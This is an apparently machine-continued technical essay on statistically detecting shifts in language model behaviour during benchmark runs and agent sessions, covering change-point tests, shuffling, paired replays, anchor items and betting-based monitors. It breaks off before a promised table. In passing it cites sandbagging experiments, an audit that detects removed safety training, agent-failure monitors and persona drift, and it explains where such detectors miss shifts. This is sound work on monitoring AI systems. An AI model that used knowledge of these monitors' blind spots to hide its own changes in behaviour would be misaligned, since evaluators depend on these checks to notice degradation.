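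The model passes 170 chemistry questions and 110 law questions, for an overall score of 70%. L_200 is 44, far above the 1% critical value of 12.35 for L_max. The estimated change-point would usually fall within about 25 items of the boundary between the subjects. A CUSUM set to detect a drop from 85% to 55%, with the threshold of 6.9 used earlier, would raise an alarm about 27 items into the law questions. Both methods indicate an abrupt shift, even though the model behaved the same way throughout.

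If the benchmark alternated between chemistry and law, the same model would pass about 70% of the items in every part of the run, and L_max would rarely exceed its critical value.

Now suppose the law questions come first, and the model's ability falls by 1.53 just as the chemistry questions begin. The model passes 55% of the law questions, as usual, and then 55% of the chemistry questions, when it would normally pass 85%. The pass rate is the same in both halves and L_200 is 0, so neither a change-point test nor a control chart can detect the drop of 30 percentage points in chemistry.

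A smaller fall would look like an improvement. If the model still passed 70% of the chemistry questions, the results would rise from 55% to 70% just as the model got worse. If chemistry were easier for all models, calibration would reveal the decline because the analyst would expect a larger rise. Calibration can't reveal it here because the strength in chemistry is particular to this model.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, describe a real decline that disappeared in a similar way, though it happened during training and not within a run. Amber-6.7B, an open model with public training checkpoints, got worse on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness, as training went on. But when the researchers fitted a single ability across six benchmarks, the model's estimated ability rose. The fit had given most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed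 the general upward trend.

### How many abilities does a language model have?

Factor analysis models the correlations between benchmarks as the result of a few underlying abilities. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied it to the estimated abilities of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers interpret the three factors as strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context.

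Models that refused more of the harmful requests in HarmBench tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (the correlation was about −0.7). If a run moved from HarmBench to OR-Bench-Hard, a strict model's score would therefore tend to drop and a lenient model's score would tend to rise.

The researchers also fitted models with one to four abilities directly to the individual answers. They tested each version on AI models that they had left out of the fitting:

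| Abilities | Held-out log-likelihood | Gain from the last ability | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −281,521 | | 66.0% |
| 2 | −266,803 | 14,718 | 67.4% |
| 3 | −260,009 | 6,794 | 68.1% |
| 4 | −257,724 | 2,286 | 68.4% |

The right-hand column divides the log-likelihood by the number of answers, about 677,000. The improvement per answer is small, but over so many answers it adds up to overwhelming evidence against a single ability. Two abilities give the best BIC, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only "at least two" as a robust conclusion.

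Predicting a model's answers on even one safety benchmark may require estimating several abilities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports tests on HarmBench in which the researchers hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them from the rest. The average log-loss, which is lower for better predictions, was 0.470 with one ability and 0.258 with separate abilities for standard, contextual and copyright-related requests. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 63% and 77% for the actual answer. The three-ability model also beat a one-ability model with a minimum pass rate, the strongest rival of its kind. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used only the standard requests in their sandbagging experiment, which probably made a single ability more suitable.

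A single factor explains most of the variation in scores on capability benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% in a snapshot of frontier models. Both studies found statistical support for only one factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% and finds support for up to three factors.

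A model's strengths can differ widely between subjects even when one factor explains most of the variation in benchmark scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one factor explains 90% of the variance in five benchmarks. It also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, which tests difficult general knowledge. That estimate is shaky because the study included correlations based on as few as five models.

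The dominant factor may also partly reflect model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early analysis that found separate factors for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. In a sample that mixes small and large models, the large ones will do better on almost everything, which produces a strong general factor. Models of similar size could still be good at quite different subjects.

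A rough calculation shows how much trouble the remaining variance can cause. Suppose abilities have a standard deviation of 1 across models, and one factor explains 75% of the variance. A model's ability in a given subject then varies around its general level with a standard deviation of √0.25 = 0.5, and the gap between two subjects has a standard deviation of about 0.7. In the chemistry and law benchmark, a gap of about 0.65 between the two estimated abilities is enough to exceed the 5% critical value. The test would raise a false alarm at the boundary for many models that never changed:

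| Variance explained by one factor | Runs with a false alarm at the boundary |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 19% |
| 75% | about 38% |
| 47% | about 54% |

These figures are probably too high for most benchmarks. Two subjects within one benchmark probably have more in common than two separate benchmarks do, and some of the unexplained variance is measurement noise. But even a third of the unevenness in the middle row would push the false-alarm rate well above 5%.

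### How well do older models predict a new one?

Jo and Wilson's experiments show that the same items can favour one model and disadvantage another. They tested seven open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on eight tasks, comparing each model's score on the original questions with its average over many rewordings. The two differed systematically in 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, by up to 15 percentage points. On a task about rhyming words, the original wording made a Llama model look worse than it was, and Qwen and Gemma models look better. An analyst who calibrated these items on Qwen and Gemma would therefore overestimate how well the Llama model should do. Jo and Wilson also found wording effects in the much stronger GPT-4.1.

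Models of equal ability can also pass and fail different items. Among the 134 models in the safety study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs with abilities so similar that a 40-item test could not separate them on any of the eight benchmarks. Half of these pairs disagreed on at least 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. This is consistent with a single-ability model, because two respondents who each have an 88% chance of passing any given item would disagree on about 21% of items by chance.

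However, the models' answers were much more repeatable than that. When the researchers queried the same endpoints again on Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse, the results changed on a median of 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA the figure was 25%, partly because the scoring depends on a similarity threshold. This suggests that much of what an IRT model treats as chance is a consistent quirk in how a particular model answers a particular item. Like calibration errors, these quirks matter most to a change-point test when a whole block of items shares them.

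Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, provide indirect evidence on how predictable newer models are. They sorted about 4,400 models by release date and used the older half's answers to predict those of the newer half. Their method described each model by several latent abilities and updated its estimates of them after every answer. They used these predictions and a careful choice of questions to estimate a new model's accuracy with up to five times fewer questions than random sampling.

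Older models are clearly informative, but the predictions were far from perfect. A fivefold saving implies that at least about a fifth of the variation between questions remained unpredicted, even after the method had learned from the new model's own answers. Wu and colleagues warn that new architectures and training methods may make the older models less representative. Their confidence intervals would still be valid in that case because they select questions at random with known probabilities, but a change-point test on a fixed sequence lacks that protection.

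In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) simulated new models that differ from the historical ones in structure or overall accuracy. Their method generally needed more questions to reach the same precision for these models. The data were synthetic, so the experiments don't show how large the differences are in practice.

Unusually strong models pose another problem. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no calibration model solved all receive effectively the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model may find some of them much easier than others. If the benchmark groups the hardest of these items together, the model's pass rate will drop there, and the calibration data give no way to predict the drop.

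### One ability per subject

The obvious repair is to give the model a separate ability for each subject. This is a simple case of multidimensional IRT, whose general form lets one item draw on several abilities at once:

log odds = a × (ability in the item's subject − b)

The analyst then tests whether all the abilities fall by the same amount after item k. In the benchmark with chemistry first, the model has an ability of 1.73 in chemistry and 0.20 in law. These two values fit both halves of the run without any change, so the test no longer raises a false alarm.

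A real drop at that boundary also goes undetected. If the model's ability falls just as the law questions begin, the analyst has no law results from before the drop for comparison. This is the same identification problem, because a model that was always weak at law would have produced the same results.

Only a subject with items on both sides of the change provides direct evidence of it. Suppose a 400-item run consists of eight subjects in blocks of 50, and the pass rate falls from 80% to 50% after item 275. If the analysis assumes one ability for the whole run, the gap is about 6.1 standard errors. If it allows a separate ability for each subject, the only useful evidence comes from items 251 to 300, half of which precede the change. The gap on those 50 items is about 2.2 standard errors, too small to be significant after a search over possible change points. If the drop came after item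 250, between two subjects, there would be no direct evidence. When the benchmark mixes the subjects throughout the run, every subject has items on both sides, so allowing separate abilities reduces power only slightly.

Estimating each ability from fewer items also makes the estimate less precise. At a pass rate of 80%, an ability estimate based on 400 items has a standard error of 0.125, compared with 0.35 for one based on 50 items. An evaluator who compares each subject with an earlier run has this larger error in both runs, and makes eight comparisons instead of one.

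A multidimensional model can reduce these problems by letting the abilities correlate. Wu and colleagues start each new model at the average abilities of the older models and use the covariance of those abilities, so a good result in one subject can raise the prediction for another. This gives a subject that first appears late in the run a baseline, but an imprecise one. If subjects vary around the general level with a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the calculation above, even perfect knowledge of that level leaves a 95% margin of about ±1 on the model's ability in law.

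If items 251 to 400 in the running example were all on a new subject, the fall of 1.39 would be about 2.6 standard errors, compared with 6.2 when the baseline is known to be the same. That is just below the one-sided critical value of 2.70, and asking more questions on the subject could not raise it above 2.8.

The analyst must also define the subjects before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could always explain a shift by calling items 251 to 400 a separate subject. There can also be more than one sensible definition. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* tested a second version of its HarmBench model, with one ability for each of seven domains of harm. This version had a log-loss of 0.255, almost the same as the 0.258 for the version based on three types of request. Because the two versions group the same items differently, they could lead to different conclusions about whether a particular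 run changed, and their similar log-losses give little reason to prefer either.

Testing how well statistical models predict new answers doesn't always settle how many abilities to include. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) compares models with 1 to 256 dimensions. In five of ten trials, the best predictions came from the largest number of dimensions that the data allowed. The real structure may therefore be finer than any list of subjects, but finer models need more data than evaluators usually have. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' model, with only four abilities, already had about 25,000 parameters for 134 AI models.

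### When one ability is enough

The benefits of extra abilities don't always outweigh these drawbacks. Hofmann and colleagues fitted item response models to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They tried two to five abilities within each benchmark and found no consistent improvement in fit over a single ability. One of the benchmarks was MMLU, whose questions cover many academic subjects, so different subject labels don't necessarily call for separate abilities.

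This seems to conflict with the HarmBench result, but the two studies looked at different models and behaviours. Hofmann and colleagues used only pretrained models, which had not yet had the fine-tuning that largely determines which requests a model refuses. Developers fine-tune models differently, which probably creates more varied profiles than pretraining does. A sample of 102 models may also have been too small to reveal further abilities.

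A single ability value should work best on a narrow benchmark such as GSM8K, where every item is a mathematical word problem. Fitting it separately to each benchmark also avoids the error that hid Amber-6.7B's decline. On a broader benchmark, differences between subjects cause trouble mainly when the mix of subjects changes during the run. A model that is much better at chemistry than law causes little trouble if both subjects appear throughout.

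Before assuming that a model has a single ability across subjects, evaluators can check the benchmark using the margin from the previous section. They should measure the margin on the newest models, which are a better guide to the next model than a random selection. If abilities vary between blocks with a standard deviation of 0.5, 95% of unchanged models will show a gap of up to about 1.4, so a drop from 80% to 50% would be unremarkable. If the margin is only 0.2, the same drop still exceeds it by more than five standard errors.

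## Tests that use random order and repeated items

An evaluator can't tell from one pass through a benchmark in a fixed order whether the model changed or the items got harder. An evaluator who designs the run can avoid this problem by shuffling the items or having the model answer some of them twice.

### Shuffling the items

Suppose an evaluator puts 400 items in random order before the run and sends each one in a fresh context. Some items are hard for this model and others are easy, but chance alone decides where each one falls. If the model doesn't change, every ordering of its passes and fails is equally likely, so the results are exchangeable. The analyst can then compare the observed ordering with random ones in a permutation test:

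1. Before the run, draw a random order for the items and present them in that order.
2. After the run, calculate L_max from the pass rates alone, as if all items were equally difficult.
3. Shuffle the recorded results and calculate L_max again, searching every split as before. Repeat this 9,999 times.
4. Count the shuffles whose L_max is at least as large as the observed one. Add 1 and divide by 10,000 to get the p-value.
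5. If the p-value is 0.05 or less, report a change, with the split that gave the observed L_max as its estimated position.

Adding 1 counts the observed ordering as one of the possibilities. It also means that the p-value can't be smaller than 1/(number of shuffles + 1), as *High-dimensional Change-point Detection Using Generalized Homogeneity Metrics* (2021) points out. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

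*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (2026) proves that this kind of test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any number of exchangeable observations. The evaluator doesn't need to know the model's ability, the items' difficulty or a critical value from large-sample theory. The search over splits needs no separate correction, because the evaluator searches every shuffled record in the same way. In the running example, L_max is at least 38.7, and almost no shuffle would reach that value, so the p-value would be 0.0001.

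The shuffles in step 3 can't replace the random order in step 1. In the benchmark of 200 chemistry questions followed by 200 law questions, an unchanged model passed 85% of the chemistry questions and 55% of the law questions, and L_200 was 44. Shuffling those results afterwards would give a p-value of 0.0001 and a false alarm, because the questions were asked in two blocks by subject.

If the evaluator shuffles the questions beforehand, the first 200 will typically include 95 to 105 on chemistry. Five extra chemistry questions raise the expected number of passes only from 140 to 141.5. The test allows for such imbalances, so it raises a false alarm in no more than 5% of runs.

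Random order also reveals the drop that the block order hid. With law first, a 1.53 fall in ability at the start of chemistry left the pass rate at 55% in both halves. In a shuffled run, the same fall after item 200 would lower the pass rate from 85% to 55% on chemistry and from 55% to 21% on law. The overall pass rate would fall from 70% to 38%, a difference of more than six standard errors.

An analyst with calibrated item difficulties can still use them. According to *DOMIC* (2026), the permutation p-value is valid for any statistic. The analyst could subtract each item's expected pass probability from its result and shuffle these differences instead of the raw results. If the calibration is wrong, the test loses power but doesn't produce more false alarms.

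### What a shuffled run can miss

Shuffling makes a shift that affects only one subject harder to detect in the overall pass rate. Suppose chemistry drops from 85% to 55% after item 200 while law stays at 55%. The overall pass rate falls from 70% to 55%, a drop of about 3.1 standard errors, which is barely above the search threshold of 2.97. The drop among the chemistry questions alone is about 4.6 standard errors.

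The analyst can recover some of this power by calculating L_max separately for each subject and taking the largest value, both for the real record and for every shuffle. But if the benchmark has eight subjects of 50 questions each, the affected subject has only about 25 questions on each side of the change. A drop from 85% to 55% then averages 2.3 standard errors, so the analyst would usually miss it.

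L_max misses other patterns because no test can detect them all. As *DOMIC* explains, a valid test at the 5% level can reject at most 5% of the orderings of a given set of results. For L_max, those are orderings with one step between two long stretches, so it would usually miss a model that failed ten items in a row and then recovered. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, give an extreme case in which only the first result has a different probability from the rest. One observation isn't enough evidence to detect that reliably.

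Gradual drift can also trigger the permutation test, as it can other change-point tests. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) describes how to build a set of positions that contains the true change-point with a chosen probability, whatever the distributions before and after it. This set shows where the change occurred only if there was a single abrupt change.

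A more serious limit applies when one answer influences the next. Suppose that in a growing context, a model passes 76% of items after a pass and 56% after a fail. Its overall pass rate is a steady 70%, but passes and fails cluster, so the possible orderings of its results are no longer equally likely, as a permutation test assumes. A test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm in roughly 16% of such runs. Randomising the item order doesn't help, because the dependence comes from the model reading its own earlier answers.

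### Replaying items in a fresh context

For a run in one growing context, the evaluator can send each item again in a fresh context and compare the two answers. If the model has the same probability p of passing an item in both conditions, it passes only in the run with probability p(1 − p), and only in the fresh context with the same probability. Among discordant pairs, in which only one answer passes, the passing answer should therefore be the fresh one half of the time, however hard the item is for the model.

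In the running example, the model passes 75 of the last 150 items. Suppose it passes 120 of them in a fresh context:

| | Passed when fresh | Failed when fresh |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in the run | 70 | 5 |
| Failed in the run | 50 | 25 |

The 95 pairs in which both answers have the same result say nothing about a difference. The other 55 are like coin flips if the run had no effect, so a sign test gives:

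z = (50 − 5) / √(50 + 5) = 6.1

The exact chance of a split this lopsided in favour of the fresh answers is about one in nine billion. This evidence is nearly as strong as that from the gap between the first 250 items and the last 150, and it doesn't depend on whether the later items are harder.

Statisticians call this comparison of paired passes and fails McNemar's test. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check whether a model has deteriorated after an optimisation such as quantisation, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory. The paper reports that the test can attribute accuracy losses as small as 0.3% to real degradation. If the two results differed on 2% of items, a drop of 0.3 percentage points would need about 9,000 items to reach two standard errors.

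The test has more power when answers are more repeatable. In the safety study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, a repeat query changed 2.8% of results on one benchmark and 25% on another. Among 150 items, those rates would produce about 4 and 38 discordant pairs by chance. If a shift added 15 pairs in which only the fresh answer passed, z would be about 3.4 on the first benchmark and 2.1 on the second.

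A significant result on the last 150 items shows that the model did worse in the run than in a fresh context, but not when the difference began. The evaluator should replay the first 250 items too. If those have 12 discordant pairs of each kind, the difference appeared later. If discordant pairs near the start already favour the fresh answers by ten to one, the long context hurt performance from early on.

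The timing of the replays also matters. Suppose the provider switched to a weaker model at item 251 and the evaluator replayed everything after the run. The weaker model would answer both versions of the later items, so those pairs would mostly agree, and the discrepancy would appear in the first 250 items. Replaying each item soon after the model answers it in the run avoids this confusion, but the replays can't reveal a change of model because the change affects both answers.

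### Anchor items

An evaluator can repeat a small set of anchor items at intervals instead of replaying everything. Suppose the evaluator inserts the same 20 anchors after every 50 ordinary items. The eight rounds add 160 answers to a 400-item run, 100 before the drop in the running example and 60 after it. If the anchors fall from 80% to 50% like the other items, the gap is about four standard errors. None of that gap can come from a change in item difficulty, because every round uses the same items.

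In a growing context, the model can see its earlier answer to an anchor and repeat it, which would hide a shift. In a persistent environment, an agent might find the solution it saved last time. The evaluator can reword the anchors or use sets of similar questions, but the wording can change a model's score, as Jo and Wilson found. Assigning the versions to rounds at random prevents a harder version from always appearing late.

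Good anchors are also neither too easy nor too hard for the model. A fall in ability of 1.39 logits lowers the chance of a pass from 80% to 50% on one item, but only from 99.9% to 99.6% on a much easier one. An item that the model always fails can't reveal a decline.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) gives some data on how many items have this room. It compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro items ten times, in separate contexts and with some randomness in its choice of words, for a total of 80,000 answers across the four models.

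In the Llama pair, 52% of the items were at the floor or ceiling in both versions, meaning that each version failed all ten attempts or passed all ten. In the Qwen pair, 67% were. An evaluator who picked anchors at random from such a benchmark would therefore waste many of them. Stronger models would have more items at the ceiling and fewer at the floor.

For the remaining items, Cacioli adapted the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error can explain:

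index = (new pass rate − old pass rate) / standard error of the difference

An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 overall, but while 306 items reliably improved, 254 reliably got worse. Llama 3.1 did worse in physics despite a higher overall score, and Qwen 3 did worse in law.

Some of these changes are probably noise, because Cacioli used a single standard error for all items in a pair. The many items at the floor or ceiling barely vary, which makes the shared standard error too small for items in between. In the Llama pair it was 0.085, so a difference of two answers out of ten counted as reliable. An item with a constant 50% chance of a pass would show a difference at least that large about half the time.

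The Llama counts are also inconsistent, with 426 changed items in one part of the paper and 591 in another. The Qwen result is less likely to be noise, because the median change among its flagged items was nine answers out of ten.

Cacioli also checked which changes a single answer per item would have shown for the Llama pair. This method missed 42% of the items that the index classified as changed, and a quarter of the items it flagged had no reliable change. Because the threshold was loose, these figures partly reflect disagreement between two noisy methods.

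Ten answers to one item before a shift and ten after aren't enough to detect even a large change. If the pass rate falls from 80% to 50%, the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors. Pooling twenty anchor items with the same drop would raise this to about 6.6. The evaluator should choose the anchors in a pilot and then measure their baseline again, because unusually high pass rates in the pilot are partly luck and will tend to fall even if the model hasn't changed.

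### Testing by betting

A sign test is designed for one look at the data, so an evaluator who replays items during the run can't simply repeat it after every pair. Testing by betting allows continuous checking. The evaluator starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) treats the resulting capital as the amount of evidence against that hypothesis.

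Suppose that, for each discordant pair, the evaluator bets half of the current capital that the fresh answer passed. The capital is multiplied by 1.5 if the fresh answer passed and by 0.5 if the answer in the run passed. Pairs with two passes or two fails leave it unchanged. When the run has no effect, the two kinds of discordant pair are equally likely, so the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1 and the bets are fair.

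The evaluator raises an alarm when the capital reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate. For a 5% rate, the threshold is 20. If the model hasn't changed, every bet is fair, so the expected final capital is still 1 even if betting stops as soon as the capital reaches 20. If more than 5% of unchanged runs reached 20, they alone would push that expectation above 1. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, covers the whole run, so the evaluator can check after every item and stop at any time.

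A process whose expected value is at most 1 whenever the evaluator chooses to stop, provided nothing has changed, is called an e-process.

In the running example, the fresh answer wins 50 of the 55 discordant pairs after item 250. If the evaluator starts betting there, the logarithm of the capital grows by an average of

(50/55) × ln 1.5 + (5/55) × ln 0.5 = 0.31

per discordant pair. Reaching 20 requires growth of ln 20 = 3.0, which takes about 10 discordant pairs. Since 55 of the 150 items produce one, this corresponds to about 27 items. By item 400, the capital would be about 20 million.

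The stake affects the test's speed but not its validity. With a stake of one half, capital grows in the long run only if fresh answers win more than 63% of the discordant pairs. A smaller stake is better for detecting a subtler shift. An evaluator who doesn't know how large a shift to expect can divide the initial capital among several stakes and add up the results.

### When the change could begin anywhere

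The calculation above assumed that betting began exactly when the model changed, but the evaluator has to start earlier. Fair bets with a fixed stake tend to shrink the capital over time, since one win and one loss together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the first 250 items contain 12 discordant pairs of each kind, 3% of the capital will be left when the drop comes. The alarm then takes about 58 items instead of 27.

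Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by opening a new bet at every item. Each bet starts with a capital of 1, and the detector adds up the capital of all the bets:

M_t = (M_(t−1) + 1) × multiplier for item t

The bets opened before the change may have lost most of their money, but those opened around it have not. If nothing has changed, the expected total can't exceed the number of items so far, because each item adds only 1. Raising the alarm when the total reaches M = 1,000 therefore guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 items. This method is called the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. Shin and colleagues also describe a CUSUM version that uses the largest bet instead of the total, but they recommend the total when both have the same threshold, because it never raises the alarm later than the largest bet does.

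A threshold of 20 would be useless for this total, because items without a discordant pair have a multiplier of 1 and the total would reach 20 after 20 such items. To limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, rather than the average gap between false alarms, Shin and colleagues suggest giving the bets starting weights that add up to no more than 1. In a 400-item run, each new bet can start with 1/400. A threshold of 20 then keeps the chance of a false alarm during the run to at most 5%, and the evaluator doesn't have to guess where the change will come.

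The table gives approximate delays in the running example when the false-alarm rate for the run is at most 5%:

| Betting plan | Items from the drop to the alarm |
|---|---|
| One bet that starts just before the drop | 27 |
| One bet that starts at item 1 | 58 |
| A bet of 1/400 at every item | roughly 45 |

The advantage over a single bet grows if there are more discordant pairs before the change, since these consume more of the original capital.

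Shin and colleagues' method also works without an exact baseline. In one example, they monitor the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's points difference in each game. They define normal performance as an average difference of −1 or worse and test for an improvement, assuming only that no difference exceeds 80 points. With a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. An evaluator could similarly define normal as a pass probability of at least 75%, rather than exactly 80%.

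### Betting on the order alone

Replays double the number of answers. For a shuffled run in fresh contexts, the evaluator could try to avoid the extra answers by betting on the order of the results. Ramdas and colleagues built an e-process for such bets. It compares the best constant pass rate with a model in which the chance of a pass depends on the previous result. A change-point creates this dependence indirectly, because neighbouring results usually come from the same side of it.

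In their simulation, the probability of a 1 rose from 10% to 40% after 5,000 of 10,000 observations, and the p-value fell below 10⁻²⁰ towards the end. But in the running example, knowing the previous result improves the likelihood by a factor of only about 7 over all 400 items. The e-process has to estimate this dependence as it goes, which reduces its capital by a larger factor, so it would end the run with less capital than it started with.

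Conformal test martingales rank each new result among all the results so far, breaking ties at random, and bet on whether the next rank will be high or low. If the results are exchangeable, the ranks are evenly distributed and no betting strategy has an advantage. *WATCH* (2025) adapts this idea to monitoring deployed AI systems. However, *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that existing detectors of this type can be slow to raise an alarm. One difficulty is that results after a change join the comparison group, so further failures look less and less unusual.

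### An audit of two models

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply betting to pairs of answers from two models. Their auditor sends the same prompts to a certified baseline and to the current version, and scores each response from 0 to 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier batches how the two sets of scores differ. Its output φ determines the bet on each new pair:

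multiplier = 1 + φ(baseline score) − φ(current score)

Setting φ to +¼ for a pass and −¼ for a fail gives the multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5 used above. The auditor can also divide the multiplier by a constant so that small differences don't trigger an alarm.

For the main experiment, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, producing ten altered versions of each. They tested each version 48 times with up to 2,000 prompts, in batches of 100. For the Llama versions closest to the original, the test detected the change in almost 80% of trials. It needed fewer prompts to detect the change in more strongly altered versions. When both sets of answers came from the same model with different random seeds, the test raised an alarm in less than 5% of trials, even with 4,000 prompts.

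Another experiment compared the translations of Llama 3 with those of Aya 23, a multilingual model. The tolerance was the difference that adding examples to the prompt makes for Llama 3. The test detected a difference larger than this tolerance in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples. The models' average translation scores were far apart, though, at 0.17 and 0.30.

Richter and colleagues compared different models, so these detection rates don't apply to comparisons between positions within a run. An evaluator could adapt the design by using fresh answers as the baseline and answers from the run as the current version. The batches would be too large for the running example, where only one batch of 100 would lie entirely after the drop. A fixed stake would also be simpler than a neural network, which has little to learn from passes and fails. Richter and colleagues warn that their test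 needs a reliable way to score the behaviour and isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which affect only rare inputs.

### Monitoring without a second set of answers

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need paired answers. The evaluator collects a small calibration set before monitoring starts. At each step, a classifier learns from past observations what seems to have changed, and the evaluator bets that the next observation will show more of that change than the calibration set does. The method uses a stake of one half and adds up bets from all starting points, as in the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure.

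They tested it on three kinds of data, with 30 calibration observations in each case:

- In restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%.
- In bird photographs, the share with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, or the share with white crowns from 30% to 95%.
- In clinical notes, the change was a real update to an AI system that drafts notes for rheumatologists. The data came from the 60 days before the update and the 60 days after it, with 300 and 190 notes.

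Methods that learned what to look for generally detected these changes faster than methods that used a fixed measure, at the same nominal false-alarm level. On the reviews, the fastest practical method used a language model to propose yes/no questions, such as whether a review mentions the atmosphere. On the clinical notes, a classifier using numerical representations of the text did better, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the drafts.

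This approach could find shifts that pass/fail results don't show, such as when a model starts reciting memorised answers but its score stays the same. But Zhou and colleagues built it for deployment, where a change in the incoming data also counts as a shift. On a benchmark grouped by subject, it could raise an alarm because the questions had moved from chemistry to law. To avoid this, the evaluator would need to shuffle the items and draw the calibration set from the same mix.

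The calibration set also makes the baseline uncertain again. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues found that 30 observations were enough to keep the average run length above its target, but that average includes both lucky and unlucky calibration sets. If a model normally fails 20% of items, about a quarter of 30-item calibration sets will contain four failures or fewer, and ordinary results will then look like a decline. With exactly four failures, simple bets on failure with a stake of one half would typically reach a threshold of 1,000 within 100 to 200 items, even though the model had not changed.

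## Runs in which an agent acts over many steps

An agent may take 1,500 steps trying to fix a software bug but be scored only once, on whether the final tests pass. A change-point test needs a sequence of measurements, so the analyst has to find something else to measure at each step.

Steps also depend on one another far more than benchmark questions do. An agent that has just hit an error will probably spend the next few steps dealing with it. Suppose an analyst records whether each of 900 steps produced an error, and the correlation between neighbouring steps is 0.8, fading steadily with distance. The 900 steps then carry about as much information about the error rate as 100 independent ones. A test at the 5% significance level that compares error rates in the two halves of the run as if the steps were independent would raise a false alarm about half the time.

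Evaluators can shuffle separate tasks if they reset the environment between them. They can't shuffle the steps within a task, because an agent can't, for example, test code before writing it.

A long task also has phases. A coding agent might read files for 300 steps, edit them for 500 and then run tests. Its actions and text change abruptly at step 300 even though it is working normally. This is the chemistry and law problem again, except that the agent decides when each phase ends, so the boundaries differ between runs.

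### Signals and reference runs

The table lists signals that evaluators can record at each step.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text) | A change of topic, goal or style | Also changes when the task enters a new phase |
| Token uncertainty | Whether the model is unsure of its next words | Weak evidence of whether a step is correct |
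| Type of action | Loops, repeated tool errors | Misses wrong content in normal-looking actions |
| Verifier's score | A second model's estimate of whether the run will succeed | Costs an extra model call and has blind spots |
| Time taken | Retries, stalled tools | Depends on the machine and server load |

Some of these signals are much more useful than others. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) found that removing token uncertainty from a monitor did not reduce its ability to separate failed runs from normal ones. Dubey also left clock time out of the final version because it varies between machines. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared token probabilities with a verifier on solutions to maths problems. With a permitted false-alarm rate of 30%, the verifier caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while token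 probabilities caught about half.

Verifiers also miss failures. Dubey tested a judge based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which detected 55% of failures with a 5% false-alarm rate. It caught all 21 runs in which the agent abandoned its goal, but only 18% of those in which a tool returned corrupted data.

None of these signals has a difficulty parameter. Instead of calibrating items, evaluators learn how the signals usually behave from reference runs that they judge to have gone normally. These runs play the same role as the calibration models did for benchmarks, and the main assumption is similar, namely that the new run resembles the reference runs in every respect except the shift.

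### Does behaviour change during long sessions?

Evaluators can't repeat a step in a live session, but they can copy the session at any point, ask the copy a question and discard it without disturbing the original. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to measure persona drift, a change in how much a model talks like a typical AI assistant.

Their main experiment uses a real coding session of 9,643 agent steps. At chosen points in the session, they ask the model to set the coding aside and answer an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language is. In a fresh session, the model usually replies that it has no preferences, but after a long one it may name Python and explain why.

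A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The control condition replaces the session with meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is the average score after the filler minus the average score after the real session, so text length alone can't produce the gap.

To find when drift begins, Ding and colleagues measured four Anthropic models at eight positions up to step 1,500. They asked five questions in five wordings each, which gave 25 answers per position in each arm. The table shows the gap at five of the positions, with 95% intervals:

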